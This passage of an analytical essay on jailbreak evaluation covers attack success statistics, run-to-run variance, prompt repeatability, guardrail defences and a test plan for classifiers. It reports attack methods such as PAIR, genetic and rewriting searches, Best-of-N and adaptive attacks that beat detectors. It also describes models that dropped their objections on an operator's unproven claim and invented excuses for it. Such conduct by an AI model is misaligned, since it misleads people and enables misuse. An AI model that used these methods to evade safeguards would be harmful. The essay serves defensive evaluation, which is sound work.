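| Bijection, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

Luck explains little of the gap between the best and mean success rates. Applied roughly to PAIR's nine results on Mistral-7B, the winner's curse formula gives an overstatement of about 2 points, out of a gap of 29. The configurations do differ, but much of the difference is unsurprising because PAIR's average includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds. Among three-round runs, the three templates average 59% on Mistral-7B, and the VSM falls from 0.43 to 0.14.

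The bijection results depend even more on which configurations are included. On Mistral-7B, one level of substitution averages 66% success and the other five average 6%. The successful level leaves every letter unchanged, so the attack works best there without any encoding. Within that level, the VSM is only 0.19. A high VSM across the whole grid therefore means that most of the settings are bad. An attacker could find that out with a few tests and would then have a fairly consistent attack.

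Union Coverage has a different weakness because it uses a larger query budget than the peak it's compared with. PAIR's Union Coverage of 88% on Mistral-7B takes up to nine queries per request, while its peak of 69% takes up to three. Bijection's Union Coverage of 100% takes 36 queries, and its peak of 81% takes one. Maple and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that different configurations succeed on different requests. That may explain some of it, but repeating the best configuration would also add successes, and they didn't run that control.

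Results for one target also may not predict results for another. Nguyen and colleagues found that persuasion prompts succeeded on 22% of 50 requests against Llama 2 7B, 36% against Qwen3-8B and 100% against Vicuna-7B, according to a language model judge that rated how specific and convincing the replies were. A separate classifier gave much lower rates (0%, 2% and 18%) but put the three models in the same order. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which tested stronger models, reports that one-shot persuasion worked on 7.63% of attempts against Fable 5.1, within one percentage point of the rate for a full tree search. Against Fable 5, persuasion worked on 0.42% of attempts, much less often than tree search.

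### Three templates or three rounds

With three queries, an attacker can try each template once or refine one template for three rounds. Maple and colleagues don't compare these two strategies, but readers can calculate the comparison from the PAIR results in their table.

| Use of three queries | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Three templates, one try each | 48% | 66% |
| One template, three rounds: worst template | 53% | 61% |
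| One template, three rounds: middle template | 55% | 64% |
| One template, three rounds: best template | 69% | 75% |

Depth does better than breadth with every template on Mistral-7B, but breadth does better with two of the three on Qwen3-0.6B. Refining a randomly chosen template would succeed on an average of 59% of requests on Mistral-7B and 67% on Qwen3-0.6B, so depth has a clear advantage on Mistral-7B and almost none on Qwen3-0.6B.

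If the templates' successes were independent, one try with each would reach 49% on Mistral-7B and 68% on Qwen3-0.6B. The measured rates are almost exactly the same, so shared failures don't explain why breadth did worse. Depth did better on Mistral-7B because later rounds were more likely to succeed. If all three rounds had the first round's success rate and all requests were equally hard, the three templates would reach 43%, 47% and 56%. They actually reached 55%, 53% and 69%. Differences in difficulty between requests would only lower the calculated rates, so refinement probably improved the prompts. On Qwen3-0.6B, the measured rates are within about 3 points of those calculated the same way, so there is no clear sign of improvement.

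These results are not enough to determine whether a strategy bank is better than refinement. Three templates from one attack are a very small bank, and the breadth plan has no method for choosing the most promising template first. The models have 7 billion and 0.6 billion parameters and no guardrail. Each configuration ran once on 100 requests, so differences of 5 to 7 points could easily be chance. Only the best template's 21-point lead on Mistral-7B is clearly larger than that.

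### Running the same attack again

Few papers measure how much a result changes between runs. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) surveyed jailbreak papers that report success rates and found that only about 5% used statistical tests to account for variation in those rates.

Ehghaghi and colleagues are an exception, having run each combination of attack and target with ten random seeds. On Tulu3-8B-DPO, the 95% confidence interval was ±2 points for both PAIR and randomly chosen templates, and ±3 points for GCG. These intervals are for the average of ten runs, so single runs have a standard deviation of about 3 points for PAIR and templates and 4 points for GCG. PAIR's refinement therefore didn't make its success rate noticeably less stable than that of random templates.

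But an attack's success rate can stay stable across runs even when it succeeds on different requests each time. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran two searches three times each against an unguarded Vicuna-7B, using 100 JailbreakBench requests. One was a genetic search that recombined fixed framing sentences. The other used an attacker model to rewrite the prompt in four streams of six rounds. They measured agreement between runs with the correlation $\phi$, which is 1 if two runs succeed on exactly the same requests and 0 if their successes overlap only as much as expected by chance.

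| Search | Candidates per request | Success rate | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 720 | 74% | 0.62 |
| Rewriting | 24 | 22% | 0.30 |

By these figures, about 15 of the 100 requests change outcome between two runs of the genetic search, and about 24 between two runs of the rewriting search. The rewriting search had a thirtieth of the budget and a much lower success rate, so the difference does not show that rewriting is inherently less reliable. The genetic search's own agreement between runs fell to 0.30 on Llama 2 7B, where it succeeded on only about 15% of requests.

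Most of the disagreement came from the searches, and little came from the judge. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had one set of replies judged twice, the two sets of labels agreed at 0.93.

The Llama 2 results also show the risk of relying on two seeds. Agreement between the first two runs was 0.50, but the third run's agreement with them was only 0.24 and 0.17. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that if they had stopped after two runs, their result would have looked cleaner but they would have drawn a false conclusion.

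The same numbers show how much repetition can add to Union Coverage. If two runs each succeed on a share $p$ of requests, the share on which at least one succeeds is

$$2p-p^2-\phi\,p(1-p)$$

A second run of the same configuration raises coverage from 74% to 81% for the genetic search and from 22% to 34% for rewriting. An evaluation therefore shows that different configurations complement each other only if their combined coverage is higher than that of the same number of repeated runs of one configuration.

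Much of the agreement between runs comes from differences in how hard the requests are. In a statistical model of all Alotaibi and Ahmed's genetic searches on Vicuna, with and without safeguards, which request was used explained 69% of the variation in success. For rewriting, it explained 39%. Hughes and colleagues found that the same requests also tend to be hard on different target models. When they ranked requests by how many Best-of-N attempts each took, the rankings correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 for most pairs of models. An attack that averages 50% success in every run may therefore fail on the same half of the test set each time.

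### Sending a successful prompt again

A prompt that has just worked is also a lucky winner. Suppose a random variant of a request succeeds with probability $p$, which differs between variants. The first variant to succeed will, on average, succeed again with probability

$$\frac{\operatorname{E}[p^2]}{\operatorname{E}[p]}$$

An attack variant that has succeeded once has a higher chance of succeeding again than the average variant has of succeeding, but that chance is usually well below 100%. For example, if 2% of variants work 30% of the time and the rest never work, a random variant succeeds 0.6% of the time, while one that has succeeded once will succeed again 30% of the time.

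Hughes and colleagues sent each successful Best-of-N prompt another 100 times. At temperature 1, text prompts worked again 30% of the time, image prompts 25% and audio prompts 15%. Lowering the temperature to 0 raised the repeat rate for text prompts by only 6 points on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and hardly at all on Gemini 1.5 Pro. (The caption of the results table gives averages of 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0, but the six models listed average 29% and 33%.) At temperature 0, most prompts either kept working or kept failing, so an attacker learns much more from one extra test than at temperature 1.

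A 30% success rate on repeated attempts is low for a prompt that someone wants to publish as a working jailbreak. It is less of a problem for an attacker, who would need nine tries for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Other tests also found large differences between replies to the same prompt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) sampled ten replies to each prompt and scored them from 0 to 1. For most prompts, all ten replies got the same score, but for nearly one in five, the scores included both 0 and 1. Even at temperature 0, replies aren't fully repeatable. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts at that setting, 6.3% of the replies changed, because grouping prompts differently for processing slightly changed the arithmetic.

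A hosted model can also change between tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports that stored GCG prompts had worked on 44 to 50% of requests against GPT-3.5, depending on the source of the requests. After the prompts' release, the success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Random differences in hosted open models changed success rates by only 1 to 3 points. Re-testing old prompts therefore measures both their repeatability and any changes to the target, and changes to the target can have a much larger effect.

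### Choosing an attack from a few samples

An attacker with several strategies has to choose the best one based on a limited number of replies. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tests how the number of samples affects this choice. For each of 100 JailbreakBench requests, the study picked the strongest of nine fixed prompt transformations and then measured that transformation's risk on new replies.

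They estimated risk by making the target start its reply with each of its 100 most likely first tokens. They sampled several continuations, or probes, from each start and weighted the results by the model's probability of producing that token. A simulated defence then steered the model away from the tokens that looked most dangerous. One selection rule chose the transformation with the highest risk before the defence, and the other chose the one with the highest estimated risk after it. The table shows the risk remaining after the defence, measured on held-out replies.

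| Target | Selection rule | 4 probes | 8 probes | 16 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Risk before defence | 53.0% | 55.2% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Risk after defence | 84.6% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Risk before defence | 47.4% | 48.0% | 47.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Risk after defence | 61.8% | 63.5% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Risk before defence | 3.4% | 3.5% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Risk after defence | 1.8% | 3.3% | 4.4% |

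On the Gemma models, 4 probes were nearly as good as 16, because the transformations differed enough for a rough estimate to find a strong one. On Qwen3.8-27B, the rule that accounts for the defence was worse with 4 or 8 probes and better only with 16. Noise is a likely reason. The method estimates a token's risk as $(c+\tfrac12)/(n+1)$, where $c$ of $n$ probes were harmful. With no harmful replies, this gives 10% for 4 probes and 3% for 16, so 4 probes can't distinguish between attacks whose real risk is only a few percent.

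Even "4 probes" is a large budget compared with most attacks. With 100 first tokens and nine transformations, 4 probes require 3,600 replies per request, and 16 require 14,400. The test used new replies to the same requests, so it doesn't show how well the chosen transformations would work on new requests.

In the Gemma 3 results, higher peak success clearly came at the expense of reliability. With 16 probes, the attacks chosen for their risk before the defence was applied scored 97.1% without it and 56.5% with it. The attacks chosen by the other rule scored 91.3% without the defence, about 6 points lower, and 86.7% with it, about 30 points higher.

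Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar reversal with a real guardrail, an 8-billion-parameter classifier that checked prompts and replies. It cut the genetic search's success rate from 74% to 3%, but the rewriting search's only from 22% to 19%. With the guardrail in place, the rewriting search therefore succeeded more often, despite its much smaller budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that the classifier recognised the genetic search's stock framing sentences, while the attacker model rewrote the request itself into something that looked harmless. Both searches against the guardrail started from prompts found without it, so the 19% rate came after more searching than the 22% rate.

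### Evidence on banks and short searches

For few-step refinement, direct evidence shows that PAIR's success rate varies by only a few points between seeds on small open models, and that its choice of template can affect the rate much more. Direct evidence also shows that a short rewriting search succeeds on substantially different requests each time it runs. These findings have been tested less thoroughly on large commercial models.

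For methods that choose from a fixed bank, reordering the requests in the earlier scheduling tests changed success rates by less than 10 percentage points. A method that builds its own bank has another source of variation, because a second build could produce different strategies.

Qi and colleagues give a single success rate for each target in their main results, with no range over repeated runs or builds. This matters because DARWIN's bank of strategies grows partly through random recombination. A mediocre strategy can enter the bank after a lucky test, but that doesn't directly inflate DARWIN's final success rate, because the final test used different requests.

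The evidence that one type of method finds more repeatable prompts is much weaker. Hughes and colleagues re-tested prompts from Best-of-N, which neither refines prompts nor uses a bank. A strategy that works on many requests might also produce prompts that work repeatedly, but success on different requests doesn't show that the same prompt will work again.

None of these studies compares a bank method with a few-step method over several seeds at the same query budget. Researchers could compare them directly by building the bank several times, running both methods on new requests with several seeds, and resending every successful prompt. They would also need to fix each method's configuration before the final runs, so that a lucky peak doesn't inflate either result.

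## What query budgets mean for defenders

The same guardrail may face one attacker who gives up after ten queries and another who can pay for several hundred thousand. Defenders can't choose those budgets, but they can make each query reveal less, slow queries down, or look for queries that belong to the same attack.

### Telling the attacker less

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) tested a model with one filter on its inputs and another on its outputs. On a set of clearly harmful requests, a standard attack never got past the whole system. An attack designed for layered filters succeeded on 71% of the requests, and a version prepared without access to the system succeeded on 33%. The filters were strict enough to refuse 15% of harmless requests. Few products could tolerate that, so a usable system would probably stop fewer attacks.

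The paper's recommendations mostly limit what an attacker can learn:

- Refusals should look the same whether a filter or the model itself refused.
- Response times shouldn't reveal which part of the system refused. This means running every query through all the stages, even after one has blocked it, which uses extra computation.
- Providers should restrict access to their filters and to close relatives of them, because attackers can practise on an open version or a separate moderation service.
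- Filters should differ from anything an attacker can obtain, for example through training on private data.

McKenzie and colleagues don't measure how much each step would help. Li and colleagues' eight-query searches did about as well without scores as with them, so hiding information probably matters more against long searches.

A defender can also return false information. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) replaced refusals with decoys, harmless replies that look like successful jailbreaks. When the target refuses, a second model receives a short summary of the request and writes a decoy. A third model judges whether the decoy would pass for a harmful answer and, if not, sends it back for revision. An automated attack stops searching if it accepts the decoy as a success.

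The table shows attack success rates on Qwen2.5-7B. DAGR is an attack that searches for varied prompts, and AIR-Bench is a set of requests that regulations or company policies prohibit.

| Attack | HarmBench: refusals → decoys | AIR-Bench: refusals → decoys |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 57% → 3% | 74% → 1% |
| TAP | 59% → 2% | 85% → 17% |
| DAGR | 92% → 26% | 92% → 27% |
| X-Teaming (multi-turn) | 100% → 52% | 97% → 78% |

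The largest drop in attack success rate in the study was 94 percentage points, for TAP on AdvBench requests. Decoys can't help when the target never refuses, which may be why X-Teaming still succeeded so often. They also added little to an output filter against DAGR, whose success rate on GPT-4.1-mini fell only from 46% to 39% on HarmBench.

A decoy ends the search, so it reduces the number of queries as well as the information the attacker gets from each one. These results therefore don't show that ordinary refusals reveal much. Zhao and colleagues also ran the attacks with their original settings, but an attacker who expected decoys could keep searching after the first apparent success or check the answers by hand.

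The paper found no loss of performance on a test of instruction following. But that test contains few requests that a model would refuse, so it provides little evidence about the effect on honest users whose requests the model would wrongly refuse. They would get a convincing but useless answer instead of a clear refusal, which could be worse.

### Rate limits and bans

Direct measurements of how well rate limits work are hard to find, but the number of queries that attacks need gives some idea. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a successful automated search typically needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. At a limit of 50 queries an hour, even the slower searches would take a little over two hours. The 660,000 queries that UK AISI used against Anthropic's classifiers would take 550 days on one account, or five and a half days on 100 accounts. Rate limits would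 therefore seriously hinder very long searches, unless the attacker has many accounts, but barely affect short ones.

A provider can instead count only blocked queries and ban an account after, say, ten of them. If the guardrail blocks half of an attacker's queries, each account lasts about 20 queries. A search of 250,000 queries would then need 12,500 accounts, while a search of 110 would need six.

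The threshold for a ban can't be much lower than ten blocked queries because guardrails also block honest users. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026), Sabolić, Basani and colleagues measured a false alarm rate of 0.35% for an ordinary classifier on prompts from public chat datasets. At that rate, if false alarms are independent, someone who sends 1,000 harmless queries has about a 0.3% chance of at least ten, which would still mean about 3,300 wrongful bans per million such users. In practice, false alarms would fall mostly on people who work on sensitive subjects, such as toxicologists and security researchers, who would reach ten much sooner.

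### Recognising related queries

Most guardrails are stateless, meaning that they judge each query or conversation without using earlier ones. A stateful guardrail keeps a record $S$ of past traffic and uses it to judge query $x_t$:

$$\text{decision}_t = C(x_t, S_{t-1}), \qquad S_t = U(S_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $C$ is the classifier and $U$ is the rule for updating the record. If the record covers only one account, an attacker can avoid detection by using many accounts. Sabolić and colleagues therefore tested a design that ignores account details and looks for similar queries across all users.

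The system turns each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then adds it to the most similar existing group or starts a new one. Once a group has five members, a language model classifies a sample of them together as an attack or not. If it is an attack, the system blocks every later query that falls into that group, so an attacker whose queries all fall there can no longer use the responses to improve the attack.

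This worked well against existing attacks. The table shows how often they got a harmful request past the guardrail, for 35 HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Query budget per request | Stateless guardrail | Stateful guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking (UK AISI's attack) | 250,000 | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9,600 | 80% | 9% |

Zero successes in 35 requests is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%. More importantly, attacks that Sabolić and colleagues adapted to this kind of defence succeeded on up to 100% of requests. The defence therefore protects against attackers who run published tools unchanged, but not necessarily against those who study it.

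The system also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, ten times as many as the stateless classifier. Honest users often send similar queries, so one wrong decision about a group of them can affect many people. In a million harmless queries, false alarms would rise from 3,500 to 35,000. If there were also 100 hostile queries and the system blocked them all, only about one in 350 blocked queries would be hostile.

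An attacker can deliberately push the false alarm rate higher. In one test, 250 hostile queries, about 0.1% of the traffic, raised it by another 5.2 percentage points. A provider might do better by checking suspicious groups more closely instead of blocking them automatically, although this would give the attacker more time.

If an attacker develops a prompt on an open model, as Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did, and sends it to the target only once, rate limits and searches for related queries would do little to stop it. The earlier attempts don't appear in the target's traffic records.

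### What tests with small budgets miss

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including protective instructions, extra safety training, separate detectors and hidden checks. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The budgets were large by the standards of published tests, but within reach of one determined person. The automated search could use up to 800 queries per test case, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The reinforcement learning attack, which trains the attacker model on its own results, used 32 sessions of five attempts each per test case. More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

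The next table gives results for two prompt injection detectors. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with the benchmark. The median covers only successful searches, and the last column is the share of ordinary tasks the system completed.

| Detector | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
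| PromptGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
| PromptGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 45 | 77% |
| PIGuard | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 49% | 82 | 54% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a detector, so a test that used only this attack would have made the model look completely safe. A small query budget also makes a system look safer than it is, though to a lesser degree. With PIGuard and GPT-5 Mini, half of the successes took more than about 82 queries, so a test that stopped there would have measured a success rate of about 25% instead of 49%. A test limited to ten queries would probably have found very few successes.

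On Gemini, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate by 29 percentage points and more than tripled the median number of queries. But it also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the system completed, and it is unclear how much protection would remain if someone tuned it to interfere less. This search had access to the detector's confidence scores, and an attacker without them might need more queries.

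An automated search using 800 queries still missed attacks that people found. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both attacked, the search succeeded on 69% and the human participants together succeeded on all 29. The comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people tried each case and the search ran only once. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded on 75%, not far ahead of the search.

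Despite these results, Nasr and colleagues think detectors are useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Training on new attacks

A guardrail can also learn from the attacks that beat it. Qi and colleagues used their DARWIN attack to train a classifier called DARWIN-Guard, starting from the open guardrail Qwen3Guard. For each training request, the attack tries a limited number of disguises against the current version of the guardrail. The first disguise that causes a wrong label becomes a training example, or the last one tried if none does. The guardrail then learns from both the disguised request $\tilde{x}$ and the original $x$ by minimising

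$$L = \operatorname{E}\left[\ell(G(\tilde{x}),y)\right] + \operatorname{E}\left[\ell(G(x),y)\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. As the guardrail improves, old disguises stop working, so the attack has to find new ones.

Qi and colleagues compared this with other training methods that used the same number of examples. The table shows the average share of harmful prompts each guardrail detected across nine test sets.

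| Training method | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks from the final 200-strategy bank | 89.6% |
| New attacks during training, from an unchanging 200-strategy bank | 92.5% |
| New attacks during training, from a growing bank | 95.0% |

About half of the gain comes from generating new attacks during training, and the rest comes from letting the bank grow. The full method misses about half as many harmful prompts as training on a fixed set does.

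It also helped against attack families left out of training. Their success rate fell from 54% early in training, when the bank had 50 strategies, to 26% when it had 200. When the bank stayed at 50 strategies, the final rate was 49%.

An attacker can have more than a 5% chance of getting past a guardrail with a 95% detection rate. That rate is measured on prompts written in advance, while an attacker can change a prompt after each failure and needs only one success. The best measure would be the guardrail's failure rate against a new adaptive attack at several query budgets.

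The training set also needs harmless requests in the same disguises. Otherwise, the guardrail can learn to block the disguise without considering what the person wants. The effect is large, as these shares of harmless requests allowed through show:

| Training data | Everyday physical questions (PIQA) | Harmless requests on sensitive topics (JailbreakBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 98.8% | 80.0% |
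| No disguised harmless requests | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless requests at all | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions detected more harmful prompts than the complete one, so anyone comparing them on detection alone would have picked a worse guardrail. Even the complete version blocked one in five of the harmless requests on sensitive topics.

### How real attackers behave

Most people who misuse AI probably don't run anything like these searches. Some evidence comes from Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this*, an August 2026 analysis of prompt logs that attackers' AI tools had left on computers. It found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate jailbreaks. Most attackers claimed to have permission or to own the equipment, and the model usually complied. Others said they were working on a security competition or a bug bounty.

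One operator wanted to email tens of millions of addresses from several datasets. The model objected that the recipients hadn't signed up, but dropped the objection when the operator claimed, without proof, that they were former users of an old website. It even invented an explanation for the evidence against that claim. In another case, a model built the basic version of a tool for flooding websites with traffic before it began to resist helping.

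Some attackers split their work across sessions so that no single request looked dangerous. One group divided whole intrusions among more than a dozen specialised AI agents, and Cisco Talos found almost no sign that guardrails had intervened. A stateless guardrail is poorly suited to catching this kind of misuse. Sabolić and colleagues tested a system for grouping queries that was originally designed to catch tasks split across accounts.

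Guardrails sometimes worked. Several models asked for proof of authorisation before testing a company's systems. But a guardrail on one product can't stop an attacker from switching to another. One attacker who met resistance switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without objection.

The logs can't show how often guardrails fail, because they come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and attackers who gave up after a refusal may have left little worth analysing. The logs also concern cybercrime, where the same request can come from a criminal or a professional tester. Requests about biological weapons have fewer innocent explanations, and guardrails against them may be much stricter.

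Still, the logs suggest that many attackers have a budget of only a few queries and little interest in optimising them. Rate limits don't stop an attacker whose first or second claim the model accepts. Checking such claims would help more, as would defences outside the model. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco's Biasini advised companies not to trust model guardrails, to log what AI agents do on their networks, and to set traps for attackers' agents.

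### A test plan for a guardrail

An evaluation should cover both the attacker who tries a few simple claims and the one who runs a long search. Suppose a company wants to test a new input classifier with budgets of 1, 10, 50 and 200 queries. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose 200 harmful requests that played no part in training the guardrail, building the strategy bank or tuning the attacks.
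2. Run a method that chooses from a strategy bank and a method that refines one prompt over a few steps. The bank should include simple claims of permission. Both methods should use the same attacker model, and each should have settings suited to each budget.
3. Give the same budgets to the resampling baseline, which sends unmodified requests and random text changes.
4. Repeat everything with five random seeds, shuffling the order of the requests. If the guardrail keeps a record of past queries, reset it between runs and mix in ordinary traffic.
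5. Have people check that a sample of the successful prompts still ask for the original harmful thing, then resend those prompts to see how reliably they work.
6. Measure false alarms on at least 10,000 ordinary requests, and separately on harmless requests that use the same disguises as the attacks.

The 200-query runs cover four types of attack (the bank, refinement and the two baselines) and need at most $200\times4\times5\times200 = 800{,}000$ queries. At the prices UK AISI paid, these would cost about $210 to $400, excluding the attacker model. Testing a whole chatbot would cost much more because the model has to write answers.

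The five seeds don't turn 200 requests into 1,000 independent ones, because a request that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the next. If the success rate is $p$, the number of requests is $n$, the number of seeds is $s$ and the correlation between runs is $\phi$, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\phi+\frac{1-\phi}{s}\right)}$$

At a 30% success rate and the correlation of 0.30 that Alotaibi and Ahmed found for their rewriting search, the 95% confidence interval is about ±6.4 points with one seed and ±4.2 with five. Testing 1,000 different requests once each would narrow it to ±2.8. Adding requests is therefore the better way to make the average precise, but only repeated seeds can show how much the attack varies between runs.

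The next table shows invented results with 95% confidence intervals, assuming a correlation of 0.3 for refinement and 0.6 for the others. It leaves out the unmodified requests, which this classifier nearly always blocked.

| Attack | 1 query | 10 queries | 50 queries | 200 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text changes | 1% ± 1 | 5% ± 2 | 14% ± 4 | 27% ± 5 |
| Strategy bank | 9% ± 3 | 24% ± 5 | 31% ± 5 | 34% ± 5 |
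| Refinement | 3% ± 2 | 15% ± 3 | 33% ± 4 | 46% ± 5 |

In this example, the bank is the greater threat at 10 queries and refinement is at 200. At 50, the test can't show which is greater. Random changes achieve more than half of refinement's success rate at 200 queries, so much of the risk comes from the number of attempts alone. The company might ban accounts sooner, which would hinder refinement more than the bank.

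To choose a ban threshold, the company also needs to know how many queries the guardrail blocked before each attack first succeeded. It should report this number separately, not within a discounted score such as ASR_STEP. It should also average over the five seeds instead of pooling their successes the way Union Coverage pools configurations.

If an attack fails on all 200 requests, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 1.5%. That limit applies only to similar requests and to that attack at that budget. If success is still rising at 200 queries, as it is for refinement here, the company could run a longer test on fewer requests. Allowing 2,000 queries on each of 50 requests, again with five seeds, would take up to 500,000 queries. The company could also let the attack use the guardrail's scores, which real attackers usually can't see, to reveal weaknesses that would otherwise take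 much longer to find.
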